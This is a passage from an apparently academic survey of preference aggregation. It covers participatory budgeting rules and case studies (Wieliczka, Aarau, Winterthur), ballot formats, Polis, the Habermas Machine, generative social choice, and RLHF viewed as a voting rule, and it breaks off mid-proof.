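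Voters have no such list, because a resident who wanted a library and got a swimming pool could not have chosen the library just for themselves. Course Match can also recompute one student's schedule from a corrected form without changing the prices, because a single student hardly affects prices. In a public vote, correcting the model of one voter's preferences usually doesn't change the outcome, but when it does, the outcome changes for everyone.

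This check relies on students' judgments of their schedules before they take the courses, and those judgments may change, for example if a professor turns out to be dull. It also doesn't show whether second-year students deserve larger budgets or whether the school should offer more seats in its popular courses.

Soumalias and colleagues suggest testing their corrections after a real allocation by showing each student two schedules, one based on the original form and one based on the corrected model, and asking which they prefer. The test would be more convincing if students did not know which was which. It would add one question per student and show whether the simulated gains occur with real students.

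## Ballot formats and proportional spending in city budgets

In participatory budgeting, residents propose public projects, officials check their feasibility and cost, and residents then vote on how to spend a set sum. The practice began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in the late 1980s. MacRae (2025), in *Citizens' budgets are quietly transforming Poland's cities, towns and villages*, describes Poland as a global leader in participatory budgeting and gives the example of a new park in central Kraków.

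Voters judge the actual projects, so nobody needs a fitted model to predict their answers. But any way of counting the ballots requires an assumption about how much voters value each project they tick. That assumption works as a very simple preference model, and it can determine who gets nothing.

### Four projects and 100 voters

In an invented town, 100 residents vote on how to spend 100,000 euros. Each resident may approve any number of projects. The 60 voters in the north fall into three groups, and the 40 in the south all want a playground.

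| Project | Cost (euros) | 35 northern voters | 15 northern voters | 10 northern voters | 40 southern voters | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skate park | 45,000 | Yes | Yes | | | 50 |
| Trees | 22,500 | Yes | | Yes | | 45 |
| Benches | 22,500 | Yes | | Yes | | 45 |
| Playground | 40,000 | | | | Yes | 40 |

Almost every city uses a rule that researchers call utilitarian greedy, according to *Comparison with other voting systems for participatory budgeting*. The rule goes down the list from most votes to fewest and funds every project that still fits the budget. Here it funds the skate park, the trees and the benches, which cost 90,000 euros together. The remaining 10,000 euros won't pay for the playground, so 40% of the voters get nothing, while the other 60% get everything they ticked.

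Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron, in *The Method of Equal Shares for Participatory Budgeting*, propose a rule that gives each voter an equal part of the budget, here 1,000 euros. This money can only go to projects the voter supports. A project with cost c is affordable at a rate q if

c = Σ min(q × uᵢ, bᵢ)

The sum is over the project's supporters, uᵢ is the project's benefit to voter i, and bᵢ is what remains of that voter's share. Supporters pay q for each unit of benefit, and those who can't afford that pay whatever they have left. The rule repeatedly selects the project with the lowest q until no remaining project is affordable.

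Ticks don't show the benefit u, so the town has to assume a value. It could assume, much as *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) does, that a project's benefit to each supporter equals its cost. If all n supporters can pay an equal share of the cost, q is then 1/n, so the project with the most supporters comes first.

1. **Skate park.** Its 50 supporters pay 900 euros each and have 100 left.
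2. **Trees and benches.** Each has 45 supporters, who now hold 35 × 100 + 10 × 1,000 = 13,500 euros. This is less than 22,500, so the rule skips both.
3. **Playground.** Its 40 supporters pay 1,000 euros each.

The town funds the skate park and the playground, so 90 voters get a project they voted for, compared with 60 under the usual count. The drawback is that the trees and the benches go unfunded, though each had more votes than the playground.

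### Counting projects or counting money

The town could instead assume that every funded project is worth 1 to each supporter, whatever it costs. *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* treats approval ballots this way. The rate q is then the cost per supporter, which is 500 euros for the trees, 500 for the benches, 900 for the skate park and 1,000 for the playground. The town funds the trees and benches first, which uses up their supporters' shares. Only 15 of the skate park's supporters still have money, and their combined 15,000 euros doesn't cover its cost.

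| | Usual count | Equal Shares, counting money | Equal Shares, counting projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | Skate park, trees, benches | Skate park, playground | Trees, benches, playground |
| Voters with nothing | 40 who want the playground | 10 who want only trees and benches | 15 who want only the skate park |
| Funded projects per voter | 1.40 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| Spending on a voter's approved projects, on average | 42,750 euros | 38,500 euros | 36,250 euros |

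Both versions of Equal Shares fund the playground and spend 45,000 euros in the north, but they leave different northern voters worse off. Each version does better on its own measure of benefit. Counting money is right if the skate park does each supporter twice as much good as the trees, and counting projects is right if people care as much about shade on their street as about a skate park.

The ballots can't settle this, because a tick shows that a voter found a project good enough, but not how good, or whether the voter expects to use it or just thinks the town needs it. Cost is a poor measure of benefit, since waste makes a project more expensive without helping anyone more. But counting projects gives proposers a reason to split them up. If the skate park's supporters had entered it as two projects of 22,500 euros each, both would have cost 450 euros per supporter and ranked ahead of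 the trees.

*Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024) finds that, in data from past elections, Equal Shares often drops one of the four most popular projects and funds more projects with fewer votes. Whether that is a loss depends on the same unanswered question about benefit.

### Wieliczka: fewer voters with nothing

The Polish town of Wieliczka was the first to use Equal Shares, in April 2023. It had 1 million złoty (about 220,000 euros) for environmental projects, and 6,586 residents voted, each approving as many of the 64 proposals as they liked. *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2023) compares the result with what the usual count would have produced from the same ballots.

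| | Equal Shares | Usual count |
|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 30 | 23 |
| Voters with no funded project | 18% | 28% |
| The same, among voters who approved at least two | 9% | 15% |
| Funded projects per voter | 1.61 | 1.47 |
| Longest distance from a resident to a funded project | 3.4 km | 6.1 km |

The usual count would have left the south of the municipality without any project. Equal Shares spread the money more widely, although some projects lost by tiny margins. One cost 50,000 złoty, and its supporters had 49,998 left after paying for other projects.

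In Wieliczka, each voter's share started at about 151 złoty and ended at 313. *Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting* (2023) explains that if the shares do not use up the budget, the town reruns the calculation with one more złoty per voter, stopping when the money runs out or just before the total would exceed the budget. By the end, voters held about 2.06 million złoty of virtual money for a budget of 1 million, so more than half of it was never spent. About half of the voters had approved only one project, and if that project was not funded, their share could not be spent. Voters with equal shares can therefore have unequal influence on the spending.

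The comparison in the table counts projects, which favours a rule that funds many small ones. Equal Shares dropped four projects that the usual count would have funded, which averaged 363 votes each, and replaced them with 11 that averaged 219. If we measure benefit by the money spent on projects a voter had approved, the average voter would probably have done better under the usual count. But the fall from 28% to 18% doesn't depend on how we measure benefit, so it is better evidence for Equal Shares. Flis's team includes the method's inventors, and its comparison assumes that people would have ticked the same boxes under either rule.

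*Participatory Budgeting* (2023) recalculated the results of other past elections and also found considerably fairer outcomes under Equal Shares. It adds that cities could often stop dividing the budget by district, and that this would raise voters' overall benefit.

### Aarau: seventeen winners and a low turnout

The Swiss city of Aarau used Equal Shares in June 2023 to distribute 50,000 francs among 33 proposed projects. Each voter divided 10 points among at least three projects. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment that helped the city choose this ballot and the counting rule. Equal Shares funded 17 projects, while the usual count would have funded seven. According to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, those seven would all have been citywide or in the central district, whereas the 17 covered every district. Large projects could still win; summer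 film nights at the swimming pool received 10,000 francs, a fifth of the budget.

In *Stadtidee*, the city's final report, Odermatt, Good and Najdl (2025) count about 1,700 voters, far below the target of 5,000. Of these, 1,330 lived in Aarau, about 6% of its residents. On average, voters rated how well informed they felt about the projects at 5.87 on a scale from 1 to 10. By the end of 2024, organisers had completed nine of the 17 projects. Another five needed more time, and three had been dropped as unworkable. A count of voters who supported at least one funded project would therefore include people whose only winning project was dropped.

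City staff found the method hard to explain. Survey respondents only mildly favoured keeping it, with an average score of 6.49 out of 10. Odermatt and colleagues say that any future round must make the method easier to follow, but they don't report a decision to hold one. *Election Results*, on the method's website, lists only one other city election, in the Polish town of Świecie in September 2023, so there is little evidence yet on whether cities keep using the method after trying it.

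### Six ways to fill in a budget ballot

Wieliczka's ticks and Aarau's points are two of several formats that organisers can choose from.

| Format | What the voter does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Ticks up to a fixed number of projects | Can't weigh one expensive project against two cheap ones |
| Knapsack | Picks a set of projects that fits the whole budget | Awkward on paper or with a long list |
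| Ranking by value | Orders the projects from best to worst | Hides how strong the preferences are |
| Ranking by value for money | Orders them by benefit per euro | Requires a judgment about every price |
| Points | Divides, say, 100 points among the projects | Asks for exact numbers |
| Threshold approval | Ticks every project worth at least, say, 10 points out of 100 | Needs a scale that all voters share |

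A knapsack voter, like a city council, must choose projects that fit within a budget. *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (2020) shows that honest voting is the best strategy if a voter's benefit is the amount the city spends as that voter would have spent it. However, a knapsack ballot can hide a good compromise.

Suppose ten voters choose among ten projects, each of which would use up the whole budget. Each voter has a different favourite and benefits that add up to 1. One voter cares only about a library. The other nine get 0.51 from their own favourite and 0.49 from the library. The library's total benefit is 1 + 9 × 0.49 = 5.41, and every other project's is 0.51. But each knapsack ballot has room for only one project, so each project gets one vote. The best a rule can do is choose at random, which gives an average total benefit of 1. With m such projects, the library would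 be about m/2 times as good as a random choice, so the possible loss grows in proportion to the number of projects.

Rankings would reveal the library's broad support, because every voter would list it first or second. They fail in the earlier example of 100 voters split evenly between options a and b. There, a's supporters got about ½ in value from either option, while b's supporters cared intensely. Under threshold approval with a threshold of 0.6, only b's supporters would tick anything, so b would win, as it should.

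Benadè and colleagues analysed the worst-case loss, or distortion, of several budget ballots. According to the summary in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* (Fairstein, Benadè and Gal, 2023), threshold approval had the strongest guarantees and produced the highest welfare in simulations based on real votes. However, the threshold has to suit the voters. In the library example, a threshold of 0.4 would give the library ten approvals, but 0.5 would give every project exactly one, which is no more informative than the knapsack ballots. The theory also assumes that voters can tell a value of 0.49 from one of 0.51.

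### What voters found easy

Fairstein and colleagues tested all six formats on just over 1,800 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person used only one format and voted in one of four imaginary elections, each with 10 or 20 projects taken from real cities. An earlier, unpublished experiment by Benadè and colleagues asked people to choose supplies for a desert island within a weight limit, a task much less like setting a city budget.

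Participants were quickest with approval ballots and rated them among the easiest to use. They also felt that approval captured their preferences best, although points convey strictly more information. Ranking by value for money took the longest and felt the hardest. Threshold approval, the format favoured in theory, was slower than ordinary approval and didn't stand out on any measure. However, *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023) notes that most formats took a similar amount of time and that approval's lead was small.

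Participants did not always vote more carefully when they found a ballot format easy. After voting, they answered simple questions about the ballot they had just cast. Those who had used points did worst, although they had rated the format as quite easy. Those who had ranked projects did best, including those who had struggled to rank them by value for money. This may be partly because they had spent so long on their ballots.

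The theory covers what a ballot would reveal if voters filled it in perfectly, and the experiment measures how hard it is to fill in. Neither shows whether the funded projects were the ones people wanted. The test of Wharton's course forms came closer by having students compare complete schedules. Fairstein and colleagues suggest similarly having voters compare whole budget outcomes directly.

Real elections provide better evidence of how people behave when something is at stake. Gelauff and Goel (2024), in *Rank, Pack, or Approve*, published data from 124 official ballots, mostly in the United States. Of these, 79 used approval, 32 knapsack and 13 ranking. Voters spent more time on longer and more complex ballots but were no more likely to abandon them. The data also include 38 research ballots, on which some voters judged the same projects again in another format.

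In most of these elections, people chose significantly more expensive projects with approval ballots than with knapsack ballots, though the reverse was true in a few. How much voters seem to favor expensive projects therefore depends partly on whether the ballot makes them stay within a budget. The people who filled in a second ballot were volunteers who had already voted once, so they may have been more engaged than most voters.

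### Does the format change the winners?

Fairstein and colleagues also calculated which projects would win by repeatedly drawing random samples of 40 voters from each group and counting their ballots under both rules. With the usual count, the winners often depended on the format and the sample. With Equal Shares, the winners were almost the same under all six formats, and sampling a quarter to half of the voters rarely changed them. Total benefit, which could only be estimated from the ballots, was similar under the two rules.

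Stable results aren't necessarily right, so this finding may not be enough reason for a city to choose whichever ballot format its residents find easiest. For the approval, threshold and knapsack ballots, Fairstein and colleagues gave every selected project a value of 1, and Equal Shares then rarely funded the expensive ones. A rule that strongly favours cheap projects will be stable partly because project costs stay the same from one sample to the next. The researchers suspect that valuing all selected projects equally caused this bias, and they suggest repeating the test with each project's benefit set equal to its cost.

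Random samples are also an optimistic model of low turnout. People who don't vote usually differ from those who do, and no counting rule can give a share of the budget to a group that doesn't vote. In Aarau, for example, Swiss citizens were more likely to take part than foreign residents.

### A committee that also set the values

The Kultur Komitee in Winterthur, Switzerland, distributes about 400,000 francs a year from a cultural foundation to local projects. Its members are residents drawn by lot. In 2024, they allocated half the money with Equal Shares and half through group discussion. Several members were unsure whether to support projects they personally liked or projects that would be good for the city.

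*Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) describes a new process for 2025 that separates these two roles. Yang and Scheurer helped design and run the process, so theirs is not an outside evaluation. Of 250 residents invited, 42 agreed to join and 38 stayed on.

1. **Choose the values.** Members agreed on eight goals, such as reaching newcomers to the arts or bringing people together.
2. **Weight them.** Each member divided 15 points among the goals. Curiosity and learning got the most weight (19%), and tradition and history the least (6%).
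3. **Split the budget.** Members said how much of the money should follow the goals and how much should follow personal votes. Answers ranged from 20% to 80% for the goals but averaged 49.5%, so the committee chose half and half.
4. **Judge the projects.** At a workshop, 36 members discussed the projects in groups, one for each goal, and each group gave points to the projects that served its goal best.
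5. **Vote.** Each member then divided 20 points among at least three of the 121 projects.

The algorithm treats each goal as an extra voter with a large share of the budget. Each of the 36 members had about 5,300 of the 380,000 francs, and the goal of curiosity and learning had about 36,000, as much as seven members combined. The algorithm repeatedly funds the affordable project with the most support and splits the cost among its supporters. Members then get a receipt showing what their share paid for.

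| | Komitee Equal Shares | Usual count, personal votes only | Usual count, group points only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 43 | 35 | 33 |
| Average grant (francs) | 8,812 | 10,855 | 11,476 |

Yang and Scheurer also scored how well each set of projects served the eight goals, using labels that members had given the projects before the workshop. The actual result scored 86.0, and the two alternatives scored 71.0 and 68.5. Most of the actual result's lead seems to come from funding more projects, because all three sets score about 2 points per project. Each alternative also uses only half of the information. A count of everyone's combined points would have shown more clearly how much of the difference came from Equal Shares.

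The personal votes are hard to interpret as personal preferences, because members already knew how the groups had voted. Members were more likely to support projects with broad backing from other groups. But they were less likely to support projects that had done better in the group votes than members' earlier online ratings predicted, apparently because these projects no longer needed help. One member said they had dropped every project with very high group points, and another ignored projects that seemed to have no chance. A project with few personal points may have been unpopular, or members may have assumed it would win anyway.

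The online ratings better reflect what members thought on their own, but each member rated only about 30 projects, and the ratings didn't count towards the result. Collecting the personal votes before revealing the group points would avoid most of this problem, but it would also prevent members from learning from the discussion, which many of them valued.

In a survey of 32 members, 30 were satisfied or rather satisfied with their opportunities to take part. Fewer understood the calculation. One member noticed that some people didn't realise small projects need fewer points than large ones, and another wanted to know how the computer program turned the points into grants. Yang and Scheurer leave open whether the result counts as proportional. Members had equal personal shares, but someone who cared mainly about local tradition saw it get less than a third of the money that went to curiosity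 and learning.

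## Predicting which group statements people will endorse

When city residents vote on projects, they choose from a fixed list. A group that wants to agree on a text has no such list, because any sentence could be an alternative. Someone has to write the candidate statements, and no participant can judge them all. Several recent systems therefore predict how people would vote on statements they have not seen.

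### Polis and its missing votes

Polis is an open-source website where participants write short statements about an issue and agree or disagree with other people's. Taiwan's government used it to discuss ride-hailing services, and the discussion led to new regulation. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) report in *Representation with Incomplete Votes* that participants submitted 197 statements, but each person voted on only 10.6 on average, or about 5%.

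Polis displays the statements with the most support among the people who saw them. This list can leave out a very large minority. If 51% of participants agree with one set of statements and 49% with another, only the first set appears. A second Polis procedure groups participants by opinion and picks statements typical of each group, but it has no formal guarantee.

To represent people proportionally, a rule needs information about which statements appeal to the same people, and missing votes hide this. Suppose a summary has room for two of three statements. Half of the participants agree only with statement 1, and the other half agree with both 2 and 3. Each statement has 50% support, but a summary made up of 2 and 3 would include nothing that the first half agrees with. If nobody votes on more than one of the three, the votes don't show which two share their supporters. The site can then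 do no better than choose a pair at random, and it will pick 2 and 3 a third of the time.

Longer summaries make the problem harder. Halpern and colleagues prove that if a site decides in advance which statements to show, then for some summary lengths the number of participants it needs grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. At that rate, doubling the number of statements would multiply the participants needed by about 2,000.

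Their own method adapts as votes come in. The site keeps a provisional selection and shows it to each new participant along with some other statements. It swaps in a new statement if this raises the selection's score under proportional approval voting, the rule that divided decisions between a majority and a minority in the self-driving car case. With high probability, the final selection then gives large groups their share. For example, if ten statements are selected and 20% of participants all agree with the same two statements, at least one of those participants will agree with two of the ten.

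The number of participants this method needs grows only slightly faster than the number of statements. But the proven bound is far too large to be practical. To choose five of Taiwan's 197 statements with 20 votes per person and 95% certainty, it is about four billion participants.

Real discussions seem to be much easier than the worst case. Halpern and colleagues tested a refined version on 13 Polis discussions with 87 to 1,000 voters. It met a sufficient condition for proportionality in 83% of trials, while choosing the most popular statements met it in only 62%, even with access to everyone's votes. However, the researchers first had to fill in missing votes with a prediction model, and predicted votes are probably more orderly than real ones.

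They also removed any statement that more than 60% of participants supported, because such statements make representation trivial. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025) makes a similar point about its Polis data, in which 56% of responses were approvals. When people agree with most of the statements they see, the fact that nearly everyone agrees with something in the summary says little about how well it represents them.

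A site can ask fewer questions if opinions have a simple structure. *Multiwinner Voting with Interval Preferences under Incomplete Information* (Springham, Elkind and colleagues, 2025) assumes that all statements lie on one line, such as from left to right, and that each person approves one stretch of it. The average number of questions per person then doesn't depend on the number of statements, which exceeded 1,000 in an Austrian debate on climate law. But the method requires a rough estimate of how opinions are distributed, and a debate that covers housing, energy and food may not fit on one line.

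### A public constitution for a chatbot

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis to write a set of principles for a chatbot. About 1,000 Americans contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 34 each. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a "public constitution", and Anthropic trained a model to follow it. By Anthropic's account, about half of the public constitution overlapped with the company's own. The model showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on the company's constitution, and did about as well in language and mathematics.

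Polis had found two opinion groups, and the organisers looked for statements that both supported. Polis scores each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. A statement with 70% support in each group scores 0.49, while one with 95% in one group and 40% in the other scores 0.38. This is a reasonable way to find rules for a single chatbot that everyone will use, but it leaves out statements that divide people. The rejected statements included one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty first.

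The direct effect on Anthropic's products was small. In 2024, the company said it had added one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Meta and OpenAI also experimented with public input, and an OpenAI grant programme helped fund the work on generative social choice described below.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

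Polis participants can only vote on what other participants have written. The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes new statements for a small group to endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the procedure for a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

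1. **Opinions.** About five people each spend five minutes privately writing down their view, in 65 words on average.
2. **Candidates.** A language model reads the opinions and drafts 16 group statements.
3. **Predicted rankings.** A second, smaller model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts. The team trained it on earlier participants' rankings with the Bradley-Terry model.
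4. **Simulated election.** The Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
5. **Real vote.** The participants rank these winners themselves, and the Schulze method picks one.
6. **Critique and revision.** Everyone privately criticises the chosen statement. The system writes revised versions in the same way, and the group votes again.

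The Schulze method can choose a winner when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose nine people prefer draft A to B by 7 to 2, B to C by 6 to 3, and C to A by 5 to 4. The method compares chains of majorities, where a chain's strength is the size of its smallest majority. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 6, which beats C's direct majority of 5 over A, so A ranks above C and wins.

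The Schulze method is also unaffected by near-copies, which is useful when one language model writes all the drafts. In the courtyard example, a slightly worse copy of the lawn would have helped the lawn beat the garden under the Borda rule, just as the paving did, but the garden still wins under the Schulze method.

### What the experiments found

In all, 5,734 people in the United Kingdom took part, most of them through a website for paid tasks. The main tests were these:

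| Test | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI or human mediator | 439, in 75 groups | People preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time |
| Revised or initial statement | 1,692, in 349 groups | People preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time |
| Revision with or without the critiques | 245, in 50 groups | Groups ranked revisions based on the critiques higher |
| Reading each other's opinions, no mediator | 372, in 75 groups | No change in agreement within groups |
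| Online citizens' assembly | 200, representative of the UK | Agreement within groups rose, as in the main tests |

The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the first result doesn't show that the system beats professionals. The third test is stronger evidence because people had written critiques and waited for a revision in both versions, so they can't have preferred one just because of the effort they had put in.

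Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of the issue minus the percentage on the other. Agreement rose by an average of about 8 points in the main tests. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

To see whose views the statements reflected, the team used a language model to place every opinion and statement on a scale from "no" to "yes". Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, in proportion to their size, and a slightly higher weight of 0.36 in the statements revised after critiques. But the scale only measures where a text stands between yes and no, so it could miss a minority's main reason for objecting. People's own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

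### How good are the predicted rankings?

The main text of the 2024 article doesn't report how often the predicted rankings matched people's real ones, but there is some indirect evidence that the predictions contain useful information. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) write in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election was the part of the system most responsible for statements that people endorsed. The small, specially trained model also did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model from 2024.

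Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that predictions that are useful on average may still be worse for people who don't write in standard English or who have trouble putting their views into words. If someone's predicted ranking is little better than a guess, their simulated vote is close to random, although it formally counts as much as anyone else's. The researchers suggest letting people see and correct their predicted rankings.

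Prediction errors matter less in the Habermas Machine than in the Pittsburgh food system, where the models' votes produce the list that a dispatcher sees. A wrong prediction in the Habermas Machine can keep a good draft from reaching the group, but the participants choose among the drafts they receive. This safeguard would be harder to keep with thousands of participants, or if AI representatives deliberated for absent people, as *Habermolt* (2026) proposes.

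### Generative social choice

The Habermas Machine looks for one statement that a whole group can accept. On some issues, a few statements that each represent part of the population would be more informative. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, set out a way to produce them that relies on two kinds of query to a language model:

- **Discriminative query:** How would this person rate this statement?
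- **Generative query:** For this set of people and a number r, which statement has the highest possible r-th best rating?

With 100 people and five statements, r is 20. The program requests a statement that 20 people would rate as highly as possible, assigns it to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings, and removes those people from the pool. It repeats this with the remaining 80 people, and so on until everyone has a statement.

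If the model answers both queries perfectly, the result satisfies balanced justified representation. This means each statement represents an equal share of the people, and no group large enough to deserve a statement is ignored. More precisely, if 20 people would all rate the same statement 5 or higher, at least one of them is assigned a statement they rate 5 or higher.

Suppose all 20 had been assigned statements they rated below 5. At the start of the round in which the program removed the first of them, all 20 were still there, so a statement existed that 20 people would rate at least 5. The program picks the best available statement, so everyone it removed in that round must have rated theirs at least 5, which contradicts the assumption.

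The guarantee holds as long as one member is satisfied, so it is weaker than it may sound. The other 19 could all be assigned statements they dislike, since 19 people are too few to have a claim of their own.

### A test with 100 new people

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy. They asked 100 US residents to explain their views in writing, which took a median of 26 minutes, and to rate how well five example statements captured those views, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally").

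In a test of the discriminative query, one of a person's five ratings was hidden, and the language model GPT-4o predicted it from everything else the person had written. The predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When a person had given two statements different ratings, the model put them in the right order 87.4% of the time. This is about as accurate as the better models in earlier sections, but the test was fairly easy because each statement expressed a distinct position. Choosing among 16 drafts of a compromise is probably harder.

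The generative query took more work because GPT-4o was bad at finding people who could agree. The team used a clustering program to form groups of similar people, had GPT-4o write a statement for each group, and then used the predicted ratings to pick the best statement. Three of the five final statements were clearly in favour of abortion rights and one was clearly against. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship.

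The team then recruited 100 new people to rate these statements and five others that GPT-4o had written when simply shown all the answers and asked for a representative set. The team matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating.

| | Full method | Single request to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of a person's assigned statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Rated it 5 or 6 | 84 people | 78 people |
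| Rated it below 3 ("well") | 1 person | 3 people |
| Largest group with a shared complaint | 5 people | 9 people |

The last row counts people who rated their own assigned statement below a certain level but would all rate the same statement from the other set at or above that level. It would take 20 such people to violate the guarantee. Both sets pass this test, though no test can cover every possible statement.

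Asking new people is a good check, because neither the program nor the researchers had seen their views. The high ratings are partly due to the matching, since each person only had to like one statement in five and the researchers matched people to statements after seeing their ratings. The average rating across all ten statements was 2.74. The advantage over a single request is small. The better argument for the full method may be that its steps can be inspected and tested separately.

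*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) extends the guarantee to models that make mistakes. As the mistakes get larger, a group must be larger, or its assigned statements worse, before it is certain to be protected. The program doesn't need the size of the mistakes as an input. Users can also limit the total length, for example to 100 words, and the program determines how many statements to divide the words among. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite view, the first view gets 90% of the words. In tests on drug reviews and a Polis discussion of city improvements, the program did better than four simpler methods on both satisfaction and proportionality.

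### Helping people work out what they think

All of these predictions depend on what people write, and participants in the Habermas Machine experiments had only five minutes to write. *Deliberative Machines*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, describes a system in which a language model first talks with each person about how an AI system should behave, to help them form and express their values. The system then builds a separate preference model for each person. These models were more accurate than ones built without reflection and needed less data, especially when people's values differed widely. These conversations are a cheaper version of the follow-up interviews that might have resolved contradictory answers about kidney patients. They carry the same risk that the interviewer influences the answers, and one program would interview everyone.

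The thesis also proposes a way to write consensus statements word by word. For each participant, a language model estimates how likely each possible next word is, given that person's opinion. The program then searches for a text that is fairly likely under every participant's model, including the one it fits worst. Its texts scored higher for the worst-fitting participant than texts from other methods did. But the scores come from the same kind of model that guided the search, as in the heart transplant study, so they don't show that the real person would be more satisfied.

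### Style and vagueness

People might endorse a statement because it is well written. The Habermas Machine's statements averaged 126 words and the human mediators' 105, and length affected how people rated them. People still endorsed the Habermas Machine's statements more strongly after Tessler and colleagues controlled for length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative than the mediators', but saw no difference in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. Better writing may well explain part of the 56% to 44% result.

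Good style can't fully explain why people endorse a statement. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, 2022) reports a test in which an earlier version of the system generated statements with some members' opinions secretly left out. Those members were more likely to dissent, which they would have had no reason to do if style were all that mattered.

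A second worry is that vague statements win because everyone can read their own view into them. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested this idea. They call a statement ambiguous if people disagree about what it permits in specific cases. If a share x of the judgments say that it permits a case, the ambiguity score for that case is

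4x(1 − x)

The score is 1 when judgments are evenly split and 0.36 when they are split 90 to 10. A statement's overall score is the average across cases.

In four Polis discussions, more ambiguous statements did not get significantly more support across the two opinion groups. In the Habermas Machine data, fewer people strongly agreed with the more ambiguous statements and more were neutral or slightly agreed, while the number who disagreed hardly changed. Ambiguity seems to have weakened some people's support without winning over opponents.

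This is useful but not decisive evidence against the objection. Language models generated the cases and played the people judging them. In the one comparison with human judges, which covered 20 policies on campus speech, the correlation was only 0.48. A measure this noisy could miss a modest advantage for vague statements. The Habermas Machine had also discarded the drafts it expected people to reject, so the data provide little evidence about extremely vague or extremely specific ones. Tessler, Evans and colleagues expect that seeking endorsement from very large groups could produce short, bland statements, but the experiments had at most five people in a group.

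Even a clear statement may not be the product of shared reasoning. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the Habermas Machine's results don't show whether a group reasoned its way to common ground or was given wording everyone could tolerate. The participants never talked to each other. Agreement rose, which didn't happen when people only read each other's opinions. This suggests that more than tolerance was involved, but a persuasive text could have the same effect. Researchers could learn more by giving group members a few concrete cases after they endorse a statement and checking whether they apply it in the same way.

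Some critics also reject the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that this goal may conflict with people's freedom to reason together on their own terms, and that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised around it. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and people may endorse it as a fair account without sharing every view in it.

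### Who writes the options?

Even a fair voting method can only select from the statements that have been drafted. Suppose three people want to lower the voting age and two don't. If all 16 drafts support lowering it, the two opponents can only help select the mildest version. The Schulze method prevents copies of one draft from distorting the result, but it doesn't add missing alternatives. According to Tessler, Evans and colleagues, the system's only step to ensure variety among the drafts was to reject exact duplicates.

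The results show no sign of serious steering. On the scale from no to yes, 96% of the group statements fell within the range of their group's own opinions. In the citizens' assembly, groups that saw more statements on one side of an issue were not significantly more likely to move to that side. But these checks can't detect bias in the selection of arguments for the drafts, or in the compromises the model never generates.

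Fish and colleagues propose a safeguard for important decisions, in which participants vote on each other's statements as well as the program's. Participants would adopt the program's set only if none of their own statements revealed a subgroup that deserved representation and didn't get it. They could then overrule the model even if its predictions were badly wrong. The check only works for alternatives that some participant wrote down. With hundreds of participants, nobody could vote on every statement, so the organisers would again have to deal with missing votes.

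## Pooling many people's comparisons to train language models

With the Habermas Machine, the people whose rankings are predicted also vote on the result. A chatbot serves millions of people who never vote on its answers. Its developer pays a much smaller number of people, called raters, to compare answers, and trains the chatbot on their pooled choices. The most common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

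1. **Compare.** Raters see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one.
2. **Fit a reward model.** This is a program that gives any answer a single score. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, so answers that raters tended to pick get higher scores.
3. **Train on the scores.** The language model learns to produce high-scoring answers while staying close to the original model.

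A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

The reward model's inputs don't include who made each comparison. The fitting procedure therefore resolves disagreements between raters, which makes it an aggregation rule even if the developer only meant to remove noise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context, which also includes differences in the instructions raters received.

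### Why pooled comparisons give a Borda ranking

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this rule is the Borda rule. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a short version of the proof. The proof assumes that raters compare every pair of answers equally often, that there are very many comparisons, and that the reward model can give each answer any score. P(a over b) is the share of raters who pick a over b, r(a) is the score of a, and σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

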